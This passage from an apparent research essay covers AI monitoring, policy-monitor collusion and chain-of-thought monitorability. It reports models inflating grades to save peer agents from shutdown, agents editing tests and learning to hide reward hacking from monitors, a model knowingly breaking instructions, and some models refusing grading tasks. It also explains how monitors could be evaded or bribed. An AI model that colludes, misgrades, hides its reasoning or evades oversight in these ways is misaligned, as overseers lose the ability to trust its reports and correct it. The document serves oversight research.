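The agency now secretly changes the chance of discovery to 4% for half its inspectors and 16% for the other half. The price becomes 2 or 8, and the factory doesn't know which. An offer of 8 is always accepted and leaves the factory 2. An offer of 2 leaves it 8 if the inspector accepts and costs it 10 if the inspector refuses, for an expected loss of 1. So the factory offers 8, and its profit falls from 5 to 2 although the average price hasn't changed.

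| Price of silence | Average price | Factory's best expected profit from dumping |
|---|---|---|
| 5, and the factory knows it | 5 | 5 |
| Secretly 2 or 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Secretly 0 or 10 | 5 | 0 |
| 10, and the factory knows it | 10 | 0 |

If the factory knows the price, the agency has to set it at 10 to make dumping pointless. If the agency instead secretly picks 0 or 10 with equal odds, dumping is still pointless and the average price falls to 5. With the best possible mix of prices, which Ortner and Chassang give a formula for, the average is about 3.1.

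New York City once did something similar in Operation Ampscam, in which police officers posed as electrical inspectors and arrested contractors who tried to bribe them. A contractor who can't tell the police from the real inspectors must either offer a bribe large enough to tempt both or risk arrest.

The scheme fails if inspectors can prove how closely the agency is watching them, because the factory could then match its offer to the inspector. It can also backfire if inspectors already differ in their reluctance to lie, because varying the incentives can create a group that is easy to corrupt. Suppose a bribe that exceeds qw by 5 would win over 6% of inspectors, while one that exceeds it by 10 would win over 24%. If qw is 5 for everyone, a bribe of 10 works on 6% of them. If qw is secretly 0 for half of them and 10 for the rest, the same bribe works on 24% of the first half and none of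 the second, or 12% of all inspectors.

### When knowing more weakens supervision

Extra information can do harm even when nobody is corrupt. *Arm's Length Relationships* (Crémer, 1995) showed that cheaper information about an agent's performance can make a principal's threats less credible. For example, an owner might threaten to replace any manager whose project fails. The owner can carry out the threat if she knows only that the project failed, but if she learns that a capable manager had bad luck, she will want to make an exception. A manager who expects exceptions has less reason to work hard.

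In the AI parallel, one monitor blocks every edit to the test files, and another allows an edit when the policy gives a good reason. An agent in a single session has no job to lose, so the parallel holds only if training has taught the policy that giving reasons works.

*The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) distinguishes information about an agent's action from information about its consequences. An expert whose actions are visible has an incentive to do what people expect of an able expert, even when the expert's private knowledge favours a different action. The decision is then more likely to be wrong, and the expert's ability is harder to judge. For example, a coding agent that has found a bug in a date library may need to write an odd-looking workaround. If training penalised code that looked odd to a monitor, the agent might learn to write the standard version, which fails. In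 an earlier version of the paper, Prat (2002) found that the two kinds of information complement each other, which is an argument for giving the monitor the result of a held-out test along with the code.

### Whether two models need a deal

An AI monitor usually has no wage, so w is zero, and qw is zero however often the developer rechecks the verdicts. The price then consists only of the monitor's reluctance to misreport, which comes from its training. Rechecking would deter such a monitor only if the result mattered to it, for instance because the developer would retrain or replace a monitor caught lying.

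The policy could also reward the monitor's silence in other ways. It might check the monitor's work in another session, so each could be lenient with the other. Or both might have the same goal, such as keeping their shared model in use. The monitor would then need no reward, because its silence would already serve that goal.

It is also harder to keep a monitor's bribe price secret when the policy is a copy of the same model. The policy can estimate how the monitor would respond by predicting what it would do in the monitor's place, whereas a factory can't look inside an inspector's mind. Only facts outside the shared weights can stay secret, such as a random draw that decides which verdicts people will recheck. Ortner and Chassang assume that a bribed inspector keeps the bargain. Two models have no obvious way to enforce a bargain, but they wouldn't need to if they were already pursuing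 the same outcome.

Agents have cooperated without any obvious benefit to themselves. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents were communicating even though OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that some risked failing their own tasks to help the group.

### Models that protect other models

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) provides the most direct evidence of favouritism. The researchers gave eight leading models tasks that put another AI agent at risk of shutdown. In one task, the model had to grade a year of financial results on the other agent's behalf. The company's guidelines required a C for persistent losses, and a C triggered the shutdown. In another, the model scored 20 of the agent's answers against a benchmark, and the researchers made sure an honest score would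 be a fail.

Each model only read about its past work with the other agent, in a company file or a memory summary that included a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. No instruction mentioned protecting the other agent, but all eight models did so in some settings, for example by giving it better marks than it deserved. They protected cooperative agents more often, at rates of up to 99%, but also protected agents they recognised as uncooperative.

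Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) gives a reason for caution. Google DeepMind research suggested that models in earlier studies resisted their own shutdown largely because the prompts stressed the importance of finishing the assigned goal. Potter and colleagues gave no such instruction, but a file containing a trust score is still a fairly strong hint that the relationship matters.

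*Peer-Preservation in LLMs* (2026) repeated the main tests on five of the models, with 50 runs for each combination of model, task and relationship. The results mostly confirmed the direction of the effect but not its size. The figures for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 came within 10 percentage points of the originals, while some for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Potter and colleagues also got results that differed from their published ones when they reran Gemini 3 Flash with their setup unchanged.

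The replication then replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across four models, the rate of misconduct didn't differ significantly, though a sample this small could easily miss a moderate difference. Loyalty to fellow AIs therefore probably isn't the main cause. The models may instead be reluctant to give a verdict that harms someone, like a teacher who is reluctant to fail a student because the school would then expel them. If so, knowing that someone will suffer from a bad verdict may be enough to make a monitor judge a system leniently, even if it doesn't recognise the system as its own copy or as another AI.

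At least one model, Kimi K2.5, seems to have broken its instructions knowingly. Another model classified the transcripts in which Kimi misbehaved, and found that in 99% of them its written reasoning acknowledged the conflict with its instructions and gave a justification. A developer who reads the monitor's reasoning as well as the policy's might therefore catch some collusion. Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 sometimes refused the task because they considered the shutdown unethical, which disrupts oversight but is visible to the developer.

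In these experiments, the models were grading performance rather than looking for misconduct. The other agent didn't ask for help or offer anything, so the results are evidence of one-sided leniency rather than an agreement.

Anthropic considered collusion between its own models in an April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview. It had used other Claude models extensively as graders and monitors while training and testing Mythos Preview, and these could in principle have cooperated with it to hide misconduct. Anthropic judged this unlikely. Its researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts from key settings, and chose a substantial minority of them by random sampling, text searches or other methods that didn't depend on a model's scores. They found few important misses by the graders and monitors, and no sign that the models had deliberately tampered with scores.

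Choosing transcripts at random is the most important part of that review, because a colluding monitor could steer researchers away from the ones that show misconduct. But a random sample can't rule out rare collusion. If researchers found no misconduct in 300 randomly chosen runs that a monitor had approved, the monitor could still be wrong about nearly 1% of its approvals.

Anthropic also ran a few small tests of whether a model acting as a monitor would overlook bad behaviour by another instance of itself, and saw nothing worrying. The evidence is weak, as Anthropic largely acknowledges, because models wrote the scenarios, which probably weren't very realistic, and Claude Opus 4.6 did most of the grading. A Claude grader might also cover for other Claude models, so its grades can't settle whether they cover for one another.

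### Hiding the author and the consequences

The grading experiments are another reason not to tell a monitor what will happen to the policy if it is flagged. Leaving this out barely reduces detection, though a capable model may guess the consequences.

Hiding who did the work also helps with the bias that Khullar and colleagues found in models rating their own earlier turns. This bias affects judgements of risk as well as of code. In *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer* (2025), researchers forced models to click a phishing link, and the models rated the action 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation.

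Style can still reveal who wrote an answer. *Mitigating collusive self-preference by redaction* describes an experiment in which models chose between their own answer to a reading question and another model's, exactly one of which was right. Replacing two words in a judge's own answer with synonyms made the judge less likely to choose it when it was wrong. Overall accuracy rose for six of nine judges.

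The researchers then had each judge paraphrase the other model's answer in the judge's own style. They expected the bias to shrink further, but it grew. With the differences in style gone, the judges apparently chose whichever answer they agreed with. Hiding who wrote an answer can't fix this when the judge and the writer make the same mistake.

Rewording is riskier in monitoring than in a reading test, because changing two words in a shell command might break it or remove the incriminating part. The developer should therefore reword only comments and messages, and keep the original log for reviewers. A monitor that doesn't know which policy it is checking also can't allow for that policy's bad habits. Requesting a specific check, like the earlier one on fixed values, would make up for most of that loss without naming the policy.

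### Cutting the channels between them

Withholding the text that a policy writes freely makes it harder for the policy and its monitor to collude, but it also hides any admissions of cheating in that text. In the earlier invented comparison, the monitor caught 14 of 20 cheats with the agent's reasoning and 10 without it. If nothing else changed, removing the reasoning to prevent collusion would catch more cheats only if the monitor would otherwise suppress more than 4 of its 14 catches. No evidence so far suggests that collusion is that common, though it might become so if a policy and its monitor shared a goal.

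The models in the grading experiments protected cooperative agents more, so starting a fresh copy of the monitor for each session could reduce favouritism as well as protect secrets. The drawback, again, is that each copy misses patterns across sessions.

The policy can also learn from how the developer responds to the monitor's reports. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) models an agent who threatens to retaliate against the monitor. If the principal acts on every report, the agent can infer who reported it. To prevent this, the principal has to leave some true reports without a response or act on some runs that nobody reported. Most coding agents have no way to retaliate against a monitor, so a developer would seldom need to do this. It would be more relevant if the policy could edit the monitor's code or grade its work.

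### Planting cases and comparing monitors

A developer can plant known cheats in the monitor's ordinary work and count how many it reports. This doesn't weaken detection on real runs, but making the cases convincing takes effort, and reviewers spend time on flags raised by planted cases.

Anthropic did a small version of this to test the second stage of its internal monitoring, which selects the flagged runs that reach a researcher. It added five transcripts from an internal exercise to a day's traffic, and the second stage surfaced four of them. With only five cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 28% to 99%.

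Detecting collusion takes many test cases, because honest monitors miss some cheats too. Suppose a monitor misses 30% of the cheats by unrelated policies but 40% of those by copies of itself. The developer would need about 350 planted cheats from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Showing the monitor the same cases under different authors' names would probably take fewer, but it would test only for favouritism that depends on the name.

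Counting a monitor's flags in ordinary use is a poor substitute for testing it on planted cases. Ortner and Chassang show that reports of crime can fall while crime rises, because inspectors may be taking more bribes. They recommend comparing inspectors who face different incentives under the same policy. A developer could similarly tell randomly chosen copies of the monitor that people will recheck every verdict, then give all the copies the same runs. If the copies told about the recheck report more real cheats, the others have been reporting fewer than they could, though perhaps from lack of effort rather than collusion.

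### Adding a monitor with different evidence

If two inspectors each charge 5 for their silence and either can report the factory alone, the factory must pay 10 and dumping is no longer profitable. The same arrangement for AI monitors raises more false alarms. In the earlier invented example, flagging a run when either version of the monitor flagged it caught three more cheats than the informed monitor alone, but also raised ten more false alarms.

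According to the April report, Anthropic's internal monitoring includes two monitors that see different information. One reads only what the agent writes, including its reasoning, and covers most internal use. The other also reads the prompts, and covers a sample of the traffic plus everything the first monitor flags. A misleading message would have to work both with and without the surrounding prompt to get past both monitors. But both are Claude Opus 4.6, so if that model were willing to cover for the policy without getting anything in return, adding the second monitor would not make collusion harder.

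The second checker is therefore most useful against collusion when it has no stake in the policy's survival and little in common with it. A model from another company could fill this role, although graders in the experiments were lenient even towards unrelated agents and people. For the working-days function, a held-out test is safer still, because the agent cannot bargain with a fixed program. But the test catches only the faults its author anticipated.

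## Whether monitoring the reasoning makes it less informative

A developer with a reliable monitor will be tempted to train the agent on the monitor's verdicts. For example, if the monitor reads the working-days agent's reasoning and flags the hard-coded lines, the developer might lower the reward for every flagged run. But training also shapes how the agent writes its reasoning, so the penalty may change that text without changing the agent's behavior.

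One way to avoid this, close to OpenAI's policy, is to let the monitor read everything but keep its verdicts out of training. Verdicts can still get into training accidentally or indirectly, though, and reasoning can become less informative even if they don't.

### What a penalty rewards

Suppose the working-days agent earns 1 point if both visible tests pass, and loses that point if the monitor objects to its reasoning. An attempt can go four ways:

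| What the agent does | Tests | Monitor objects? | Reward without the penalty | Reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-codes the answers and says so | Pass | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| Hard-codes the answers without saying so | Pass | No | 1 | 1 |
| Writes correct calendar logic | Pass | No | 1 | 1 |
| Makes an honest attempt that fails | Fail | No | 0 | 0 |

The penalty makes open cheating worthless, but it gives silent cheating and honest success the same score, and nothing else in training distinguishes them.

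Reinforcement learning typically samples several attempts at a task and makes the policy more likely to repeat those that scored above average. Suppose that, of 16 attempts, 10 cheat openly, 3 cheat silently, 1 succeeds honestly and 2 fail honestly. If the penalty removes the reward for open cheating, only the three silent cheats and the one honest success still score, so the next round of training mostly reinforces silent cheating. If six attempts had succeeded honestly, the same penalty would mostly have reinforced honest work. The agent can learn to cheat silently without planning to, or even knowing that a monitor exists.

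Baker, Huizinga and colleagues tested such a penalty in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), using a model less advanced than OpenAI's best at the time. The model had to make failing tests pass in small programming projects. It was able to edit the tests, although it had instructions not to. The researchers counted a run as cheating if the code passed every test but failed at least one after they undid the model's changes to the tests.

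Without a penalty, the agent cheated more as training went on, and it did so openly in its reasoning. Late in training, a GPT-4o monitor that read only the reasoning caught nearly all of the cheating. At first, adding the monitor's verdict to the reward produced a more capable agent that cheated no more than the unpenalised one. With much more training, the agent learned to hide its intent and still cheated at a significant rate.

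The early improvement makes the penalty tempting, because a developer who looked only at the first part of training would conclude that it worked. The monitor's own figures would keep looking good later because it would find less to flag. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers may have to accept a somewhat less capable or more expensive model, a "monitorability tax", in return for reasoning they can still use.

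Baker and colleagues also describe a weaker form of pressure that a ban on grading wouldn't remove. When their monitor exposed a bug in a training task, they fixed it. But if a developer fixes only the bugs that the monitor finds, the policy can still earn rewards from the bugs that the monitor misses. They found no evidence of this effect. A developer who trained ten versions of a policy and released the one with the fewest flags would also be selecting on the monitor's output, though far more weakly than by changing the reward in every run.

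### Grading by accident

In 2026, OpenAI discovered through a new automated system that it had unknowingly broken its policy against directly grading its reasoning models' chains of thought. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* lists the affected models as GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.3 mini, GPT-5.4 mini and the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 was unaffected. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability, but said it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure.

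OpenAI shared a draft with Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, and added information in response to its criticisms. Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* explains that the graders were language models that read whole runs and scored them. Some received the policy's reasoning along with its actions. No one had set out to reward or punish particular thoughts, so the pressure on the reasoning depended on how much it affected the graders' scores.

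OpenAI had two main pieces of evidence that the damage was small. Graders that saw the reasoning gave about the same scores as graders that didn't, and the models' scores on a set of monitorability tests stayed fairly constant over the affected training. For GPT-5.4 Instant, the company also repeated the training and found no effect on the monitorability score. It didn't repeat the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

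Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI. Its reviewer judged that the evidence removed about 80% of the concern the accident would otherwise have caused. A large, general effect would probably have shown up in one of the two measurements.

A narrow effect might not have shown up in the monitorability score. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training runs. In the review's hypothetical example, the model mentioned in its reasoning that it wanted power in 0.1% of those runs, and the grader marked it down only then. That would be 15 runs in every million (the review's own figure is ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error). The model might learn to stop mentioning such goals while the rest of its reasoning, and its monitorability score, stayed the same.

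Comparing the graders wouldn't reveal this either. Two graders that both lack the reasoning can disagree because their instructions differ slightly. If they disagree 3% of the time, say, a 1% effect from seeing the reasoning is easy to miss.

Whether such rare pressure could matter depends on the amount of training. Redwood's reviewer guesses that the run might have used ten trillion tokens, in which case 15 in a million would be 150 million tokens. That could be more training than in much of the published research on this question. OpenAI treats the true amount as commercially sensitive. It reported experiments in which training pressure did not change several properties of the reasoning. All but one of these experiments applied the pressure to more samples than the accident did. Redwood found this evidence convincing for the properties OpenAI tested, such as how confident the reasoning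 sounded, but less convincing for rare admissions of bad motives.

The reviewer put the chance that the accident had suppressed admissions of this kind at about 3%. Even if it had, a monitor would probably still catch the model reasoning through a harmful act. But the developer would lose an early sign that something is wrong with the model's aims.

According to the review, the post is reasonable if readers assume that the gaps have innocent explanations, but "absolutely not convincing" if they suspect OpenAI of reporting selectively.

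Anthropic had made a similar mistake on a larger scale. According to Redwood, graders could see the reasoning in 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Two leading developers had therefore graded the reasoning even though both wanted to avoid it. A rule against using the monitor's verdicts in training is too narrow. A grader with no monitoring role can apply the same pressure, so the developer has to check what every grader receives.

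Hiding the reasoning from every grader doesn't fully protect it either. Redwood's reviewer points out that rewarding or penalising a model's outputs can also change how it reasons, because habits learned in the outputs spread to the reasoning. OpenAI also sometimes trains models on text from earlier models, which could pass on any bad habits in the earlier models' reasoning. The reviewer thinks either effect could plausibly matter more than the accident did.

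### A reward for reasoning that predicts the output

Anwar and colleagues offer the strongest reply to the view that developers should leave the reasoning alone. They argue that monitorability depends on what a policy has learned, so training can improve or damage it. Their method adds a reward for reasoning that helps predict what the agent will do.

For each prompt x, the policy produces K attempts, each with its own reasoning z and output o. The researchers take one output and calculate how probable it is after the reasoning that led to it. They compare this with its average probability after the reasoning from all K attempts:

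Î = log π(o | z, x) − log [(1/K) · Σₖ π(o | zₖ, x)]

Here π(o | z, x) is the probability that the policy writes output o after prompt x and reasoning z. The average of Î over many attempts is a conservative estimate of I(O; Z | X), which measures how much the reasoning reveals about the output.

Suppose the working-days agent makes four attempts. In one, it writes that it will return the expected numbers, and then does. The probability of that output is 0.8 after its own reasoning but only 0.1 after each of the other three, which plan real calendar logic. The average is (0.8 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1)/4 = 0.275, so Î = log(0.8/0.275), or about 1.07 nats. If the agent had instead written the same bland paragraph in all four attempts, the output would be equally probable after each of them, and Î would be zero. (A real program has a minuscule probability, but only the ratio matters.)

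The average includes the attempt's own reasoning, so the ratio cannot exceed K. The researchers used 16 attempts, which limits Î to log 16, or about 2.77 nats. They also divided Î by output length so that longer outputs wouldn't earn more, then multiplied it by a constant and capped the result. The constants and caps differed between tasks, so a developer adopting the method would probably have to tune them.

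This reward requires no examples of cheating and no monitor. An agent can earn it whether it announces a cheat or an honest plan. It is therefore very different from a penalty for incriminating reasoning, although both influence what the agent writes.

The experiments used the three flawed tasks described earlier, in Python, maths and Lean. The researchers compared training on the flawed grade alone, on the grade plus a reward for the monitor's approval, and on both plus the new transparency reward. On all three tasks, the monitor was less accurate when the agent was also rewarded for the monitor's approval than when it was trained on the grade alone. In the Python task, the agent hacked less for about 400 steps and then went back to hacking, much as in the 2025 experiment.

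With the transparency reward added, the monitor's accuracy stayed high in Python and maths. The agent stopped hacking in Python and never started in maths, probably because an agent that reveals its cheating loses the monitor's approval, so honest work is the easiest way to earn both rewards. In Lean, hacking fell substantially but didn't stop, and the monitor's accuracy didn't stay as high.

For comparison, the researchers also trained a policy with a reward that used the true labels. The policy earned a point when the monitor was right and lost one when it was wrong. In Python and maths, the transparency reward led to a final monitor accuracy close to that of this policy, without using any labels.

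The researchers then had another model score the final policies' reasoning from 0 to 4 for coverage, the measure of completeness that Emmons and colleagues used:

| Training reward | Python | Maths | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed grade | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
| Flawed grade and monitor's approval | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
| Both, plus transparency reward | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

Coverage improved most in Python and Lean. In maths, rewarding the monitor's approval had already raised coverage almost as far, perhaps because the model rarely hacked in two of the three training runs with that reward.

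The same model also scored legibility. Every policy got at least 3.94 out of 4, including those whose reasoning gave the monitor almost no information, so a developer who checked only that the reasoning was in clear English would have missed the problem.

### What the transparency reward leaves out

Training rewards any information about the output, including details that have nothing to do with cheating. Anwar and colleagues show that if training only adds relevant information to the reasoning, monitoring for any property can't get worse. They acknowledge that real training may also remove some relevant information.

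The method has another gap because its reward compares attempts with one another. If the agent hard-codes the same two lines in all 16 attempts and says so each time, every piece of reasoning predicts the output equally well, so the agent gets no reward for admitting it. The method therefore works best before the agent uses the same cheat in every attempt.

It also does little to reveal an agent's motives. An agent that leaves out public holidays on purpose can make its function perfectly predictable by writing "count weekdays only". Its reward would be no higher if it also admitted that it knew about the holidays.

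A model might also learn to earn the reward without becoming more candid. To test this, the researchers trained GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI, on difficult science questions and told it how the reward worked. The share of reasoning texts containing at least two copies of the model's answer rose from 4% to 26% with the more detailed description and to 55% with a vaguer one. A judge model found deliberate gaming in only about 1% of runs, and the estimated information didn't rise much. The test lasted 500 training steps, so it is weak evidence about a long training run.

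Training with the transparency reward may make a model less capable. Under ordinary instructions, GPT-OSS-120B was right 81.6% of the time when trained with this reward, compared with 91.4% when trained on the task alone. But the gap vanished in the versions that described the reward, which suggests that much of it could be chance.

A follow-up paper, *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar and Bakker, 2026), proposes using the reward in a separate stage after other training. Anwar and Bakker tried this on three models whose reasoning had become less useful to a monitor because of earlier training: one had been trained to shorten its reasoning, one had been trained against a monitor, and one had been trained on synthetic documents. The extra stage recovered most or all of the lost monitorability. If this also works on frontier models, a developer might be able to repair accidental damage without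 knowing exactly what caused it.

The 25 experts UK AISI interviewed for its May 2026 report on oversight disagreed about, among other things, whether training a model to support oversight improves its behaviour in real use or only in training. The experiments so far can't settle this, because the researchers trained and tested their models on similar tasks.

### Uninformative reasoning without any pressure

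In Anwar and colleagues' maths and Lean runs, the reasoning came to reveal less about the output even when nobody rewarded or penalised it, which is the most awkward result for the policy of leaving the reasoning alone. The models trained only on the flawed grades ended up with the sincere-looking reasoning described earlier, and the monitor's accuracy fell sharply during training.

A plausible explanation is that the reward had stopped depending on the reasoning. Once the maths agent had learned to submit negative numbers, it could get the reward whatever its reasoning said, so training did not reward it for keeping the reasoning connected to the answer. In Baker and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the unpenalised agent became easier to catch as training went on, perhaps because editing a test suite takes some planning.

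Evidence from larger models was more reassuring at first. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, from December 2025, found that reinforcement learning at the scale then used for frontier models didn't appear to reduce monitorability meaningfully, and that models that thought longer tended to be easier to monitor. The maths and Lean results came from small models and deliberately flawed graders, but real graders also have flaws, and developers usually don't know what they are.

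When training in Python and maths rewarded the monitor's approval, the monitor's accuracy fell, and so did the estimate of how much the reasoning revealed about the output. A developer could therefore track that estimate as a warning sign, without labels and without feeding it into the reward. This wouldn't have worked in Lean, where the estimate and the monitor's accuracy were barely related.

### When the policy knows that a monitor is reading

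Training changes how a policy writes over thousands of runs, but awareness that its reasoning may be read can change it within a single run, even if no grader has ever seen that reasoning. The instructions might mention a monitor, or the policy might have learned from its training text that developers read chains of thought.

Knowing that it is monitored can make a model's reasoning less informative only if the model can control what it writes there. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* measured this control by giving 13 reasoning models more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combined an ordinary problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding a certain word. The score was the share of cases in which the reasoning followed the instruction.

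Frontier models scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. Models often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction but kept breaking it. Telling them they were being monitored raised the scores only slightly. Larger models had somewhat more control, but control fell as models reasoned for longer. In one small open model, it also fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning on maths.

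OpenAI presented this as good news but cautioned that following a style instruction is only a stand-in for hiding a bad motive. It also said it didn't know why control was so low or whether it would stay low.

The rate was much higher for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum, quotes the model's system card, the safety report that OpenAI published with it. When its reasoning ran to between 750 and 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instructions in 60.9% of cases. Of two earlier models, GPT-5.6 Sol followed them in 16.1% of cases and GPT-5.5 Thinking in only 1.7%.

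Astra writes less reasoning when told that a monitor reads it, particularly when misbehaving. OpenAI says the monitors it uses in practice, which see both the reasoning and the actions, still work reliably. The company also found no sign that Astra could hide complicated reasoning that a task required it to write down.

Keeping the monitor secret probably won't solve the problem, because models increasingly suspect they are being monitored. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on UK AISI's findings, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of the runs in one pre-release test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

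A developer can still measure how much awareness of monitoring matters by giving the policy the same tasks with and without a notice about monitoring. If the reasoning is less useful to the monitor when the notice is present, tests without the notice will overstate how well the monitor works on a policy that has guessed it is being monitored. The comparison will underestimate the effect of awareness if the policy suspects a monitor in both versions.

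### More thinking without writing

*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (OpenAI, November 2026) is a broader study of what makes reasoning harder to monitor. It used two indirect measures: how much a model can do without writing any reasoning, and how well it can control the reasoning it does write.

Better pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, improved models' ability to do without written reasoning. Models with lower perplexity, meaning they predicted text better, could do more without it, as could models with certain changes to their architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could both increase control. In the March result, however, reinforcement learning reduced control in a small maths model, so a developer shouldn't assume that more of it will help.

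The link with pretraining is more worrying than the accidents, since a developer can avoid accidentally grading reasoning but won't want to stop making its models better at predicting text. OpenAI concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

UK AISI reached a similar conclusion from its own tests the following month. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. In the accompanying paper, Taylor and colleagues write that some are weakening faster than they expected.

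凤凰网科技 reports that Astra could solve maths problems without written work that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For the models AISI had tested before, the limit was problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes.

The size of the rise is uncertain because both of the times AISI reported are estimates. In an assessment for Astra's system card, AISI had warned that some of the problems might have appeared in the model's training data, which would inflate the result. Competition maths may also be a poor guide to other work. But even a limit well below 40 minutes would allow a lot of unwritten thought, so a moderately clever cheat that once had to appear in the written reasoning might no longer have to.

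People disagree about why Astra changed so much. OpenAI attributes the decline to the model's greater intelligence, not to pressure on the reasoning or the new architecture. That architecture reportedly uses recurrent depth, which passes text through some of the same layers repeatedly. This weakens the argument from Korbak and colleagues that a model with a fixed number of layers must write down its intermediate steps. *Astra is hard to monitor* accepts that Astra uses only a little recurrent depth, but argues that the decline departed too far from the previous trend for intelligence alone to explain it.

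If one design choice caused the decline, developers can reverse it. If the decline follows from intelligence, they can slow its effects, for instance by running a smaller model for longer. OpenAI's December 2025 study found that a smaller model given more time to reason could match a larger one that reasoned briefly. The smaller model was easier to monitor but needed more computing. Developers could also rely more on activations, with the drawbacks already described.

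AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misconduct is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out. But it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

### Making developers report it

In 2025, Korbak and colleagues asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect monitorability. Under more recent proposals, developers would publish measurements so that outsiders could see the effect too.

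Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, recommend five indicators, which they chose from 21 candidates:

| Indicator | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Outside access to the reasoning and details of the architecture | Whether the model still needs written reasoning for complex work |
| Naturalness | Whether a person can follow the text |
| Faithfulness | Whether the text reflects the computation behind the answer |
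| Detection | How much harmful behaviour escapes the monitor |
| Uplift | How much better the monitor does with the reasoning than with the actions alone |

They checked what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published up to mid-October 2026. None had reported all five indicators, but each indicator had been reported by at least one company, so reporting all five seems feasible. The figures mostly came from the companies' private tests, which makes them hard to compare or reproduce.

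The proposal aims to reveal a gradual decline in monitorability before monitoring fails, and to make developers more willing to make sacrifices for monitorability by showing each of them that its competitors are doing the same. The case of Astra suggests the second aim may be hard to achieve. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI disclosed the model's substantial decline in monitorability, drew considerable criticism and released the model anyway.

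Developers also have reasons to refuse outside access. Competitors could train their own models on the raw reasoning, and it sometimes contains dangerous information. Davies and Bearman would therefore limit access to qualified third parties, and they recommend repeating their audit with evaluators inside the companies or with an independent verification organisation.

The indicators aren't equally informative. In the experiments by Anwar and colleagues, naturalness would have stayed almost perfect while the monitor failed. Detection and uplift would have shown the failure, but only to someone with labelled cases of cheating. If a company can publish only a few numbers, those two seem the most valuable.

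In March, OpenAI promised to report its models' control over their reasoning in system cards, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking. Outsiders learned of the jump in Astra's control through this reporting. On December 5, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) called on every frontier developer to publish how its models' perplexity relates to what they can do without written reasoning, as OpenAI has done. That relationship could help predict the loss of monitorability before a developer finishes training its next model.

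None of the five indicators covers how often graders saw the reasoning during training. Outsiders know those figures (1.5% for GPT-5.4 Thinking and 8% for three Claude models) only because the companies found their own mistakes and chose to disclose them.
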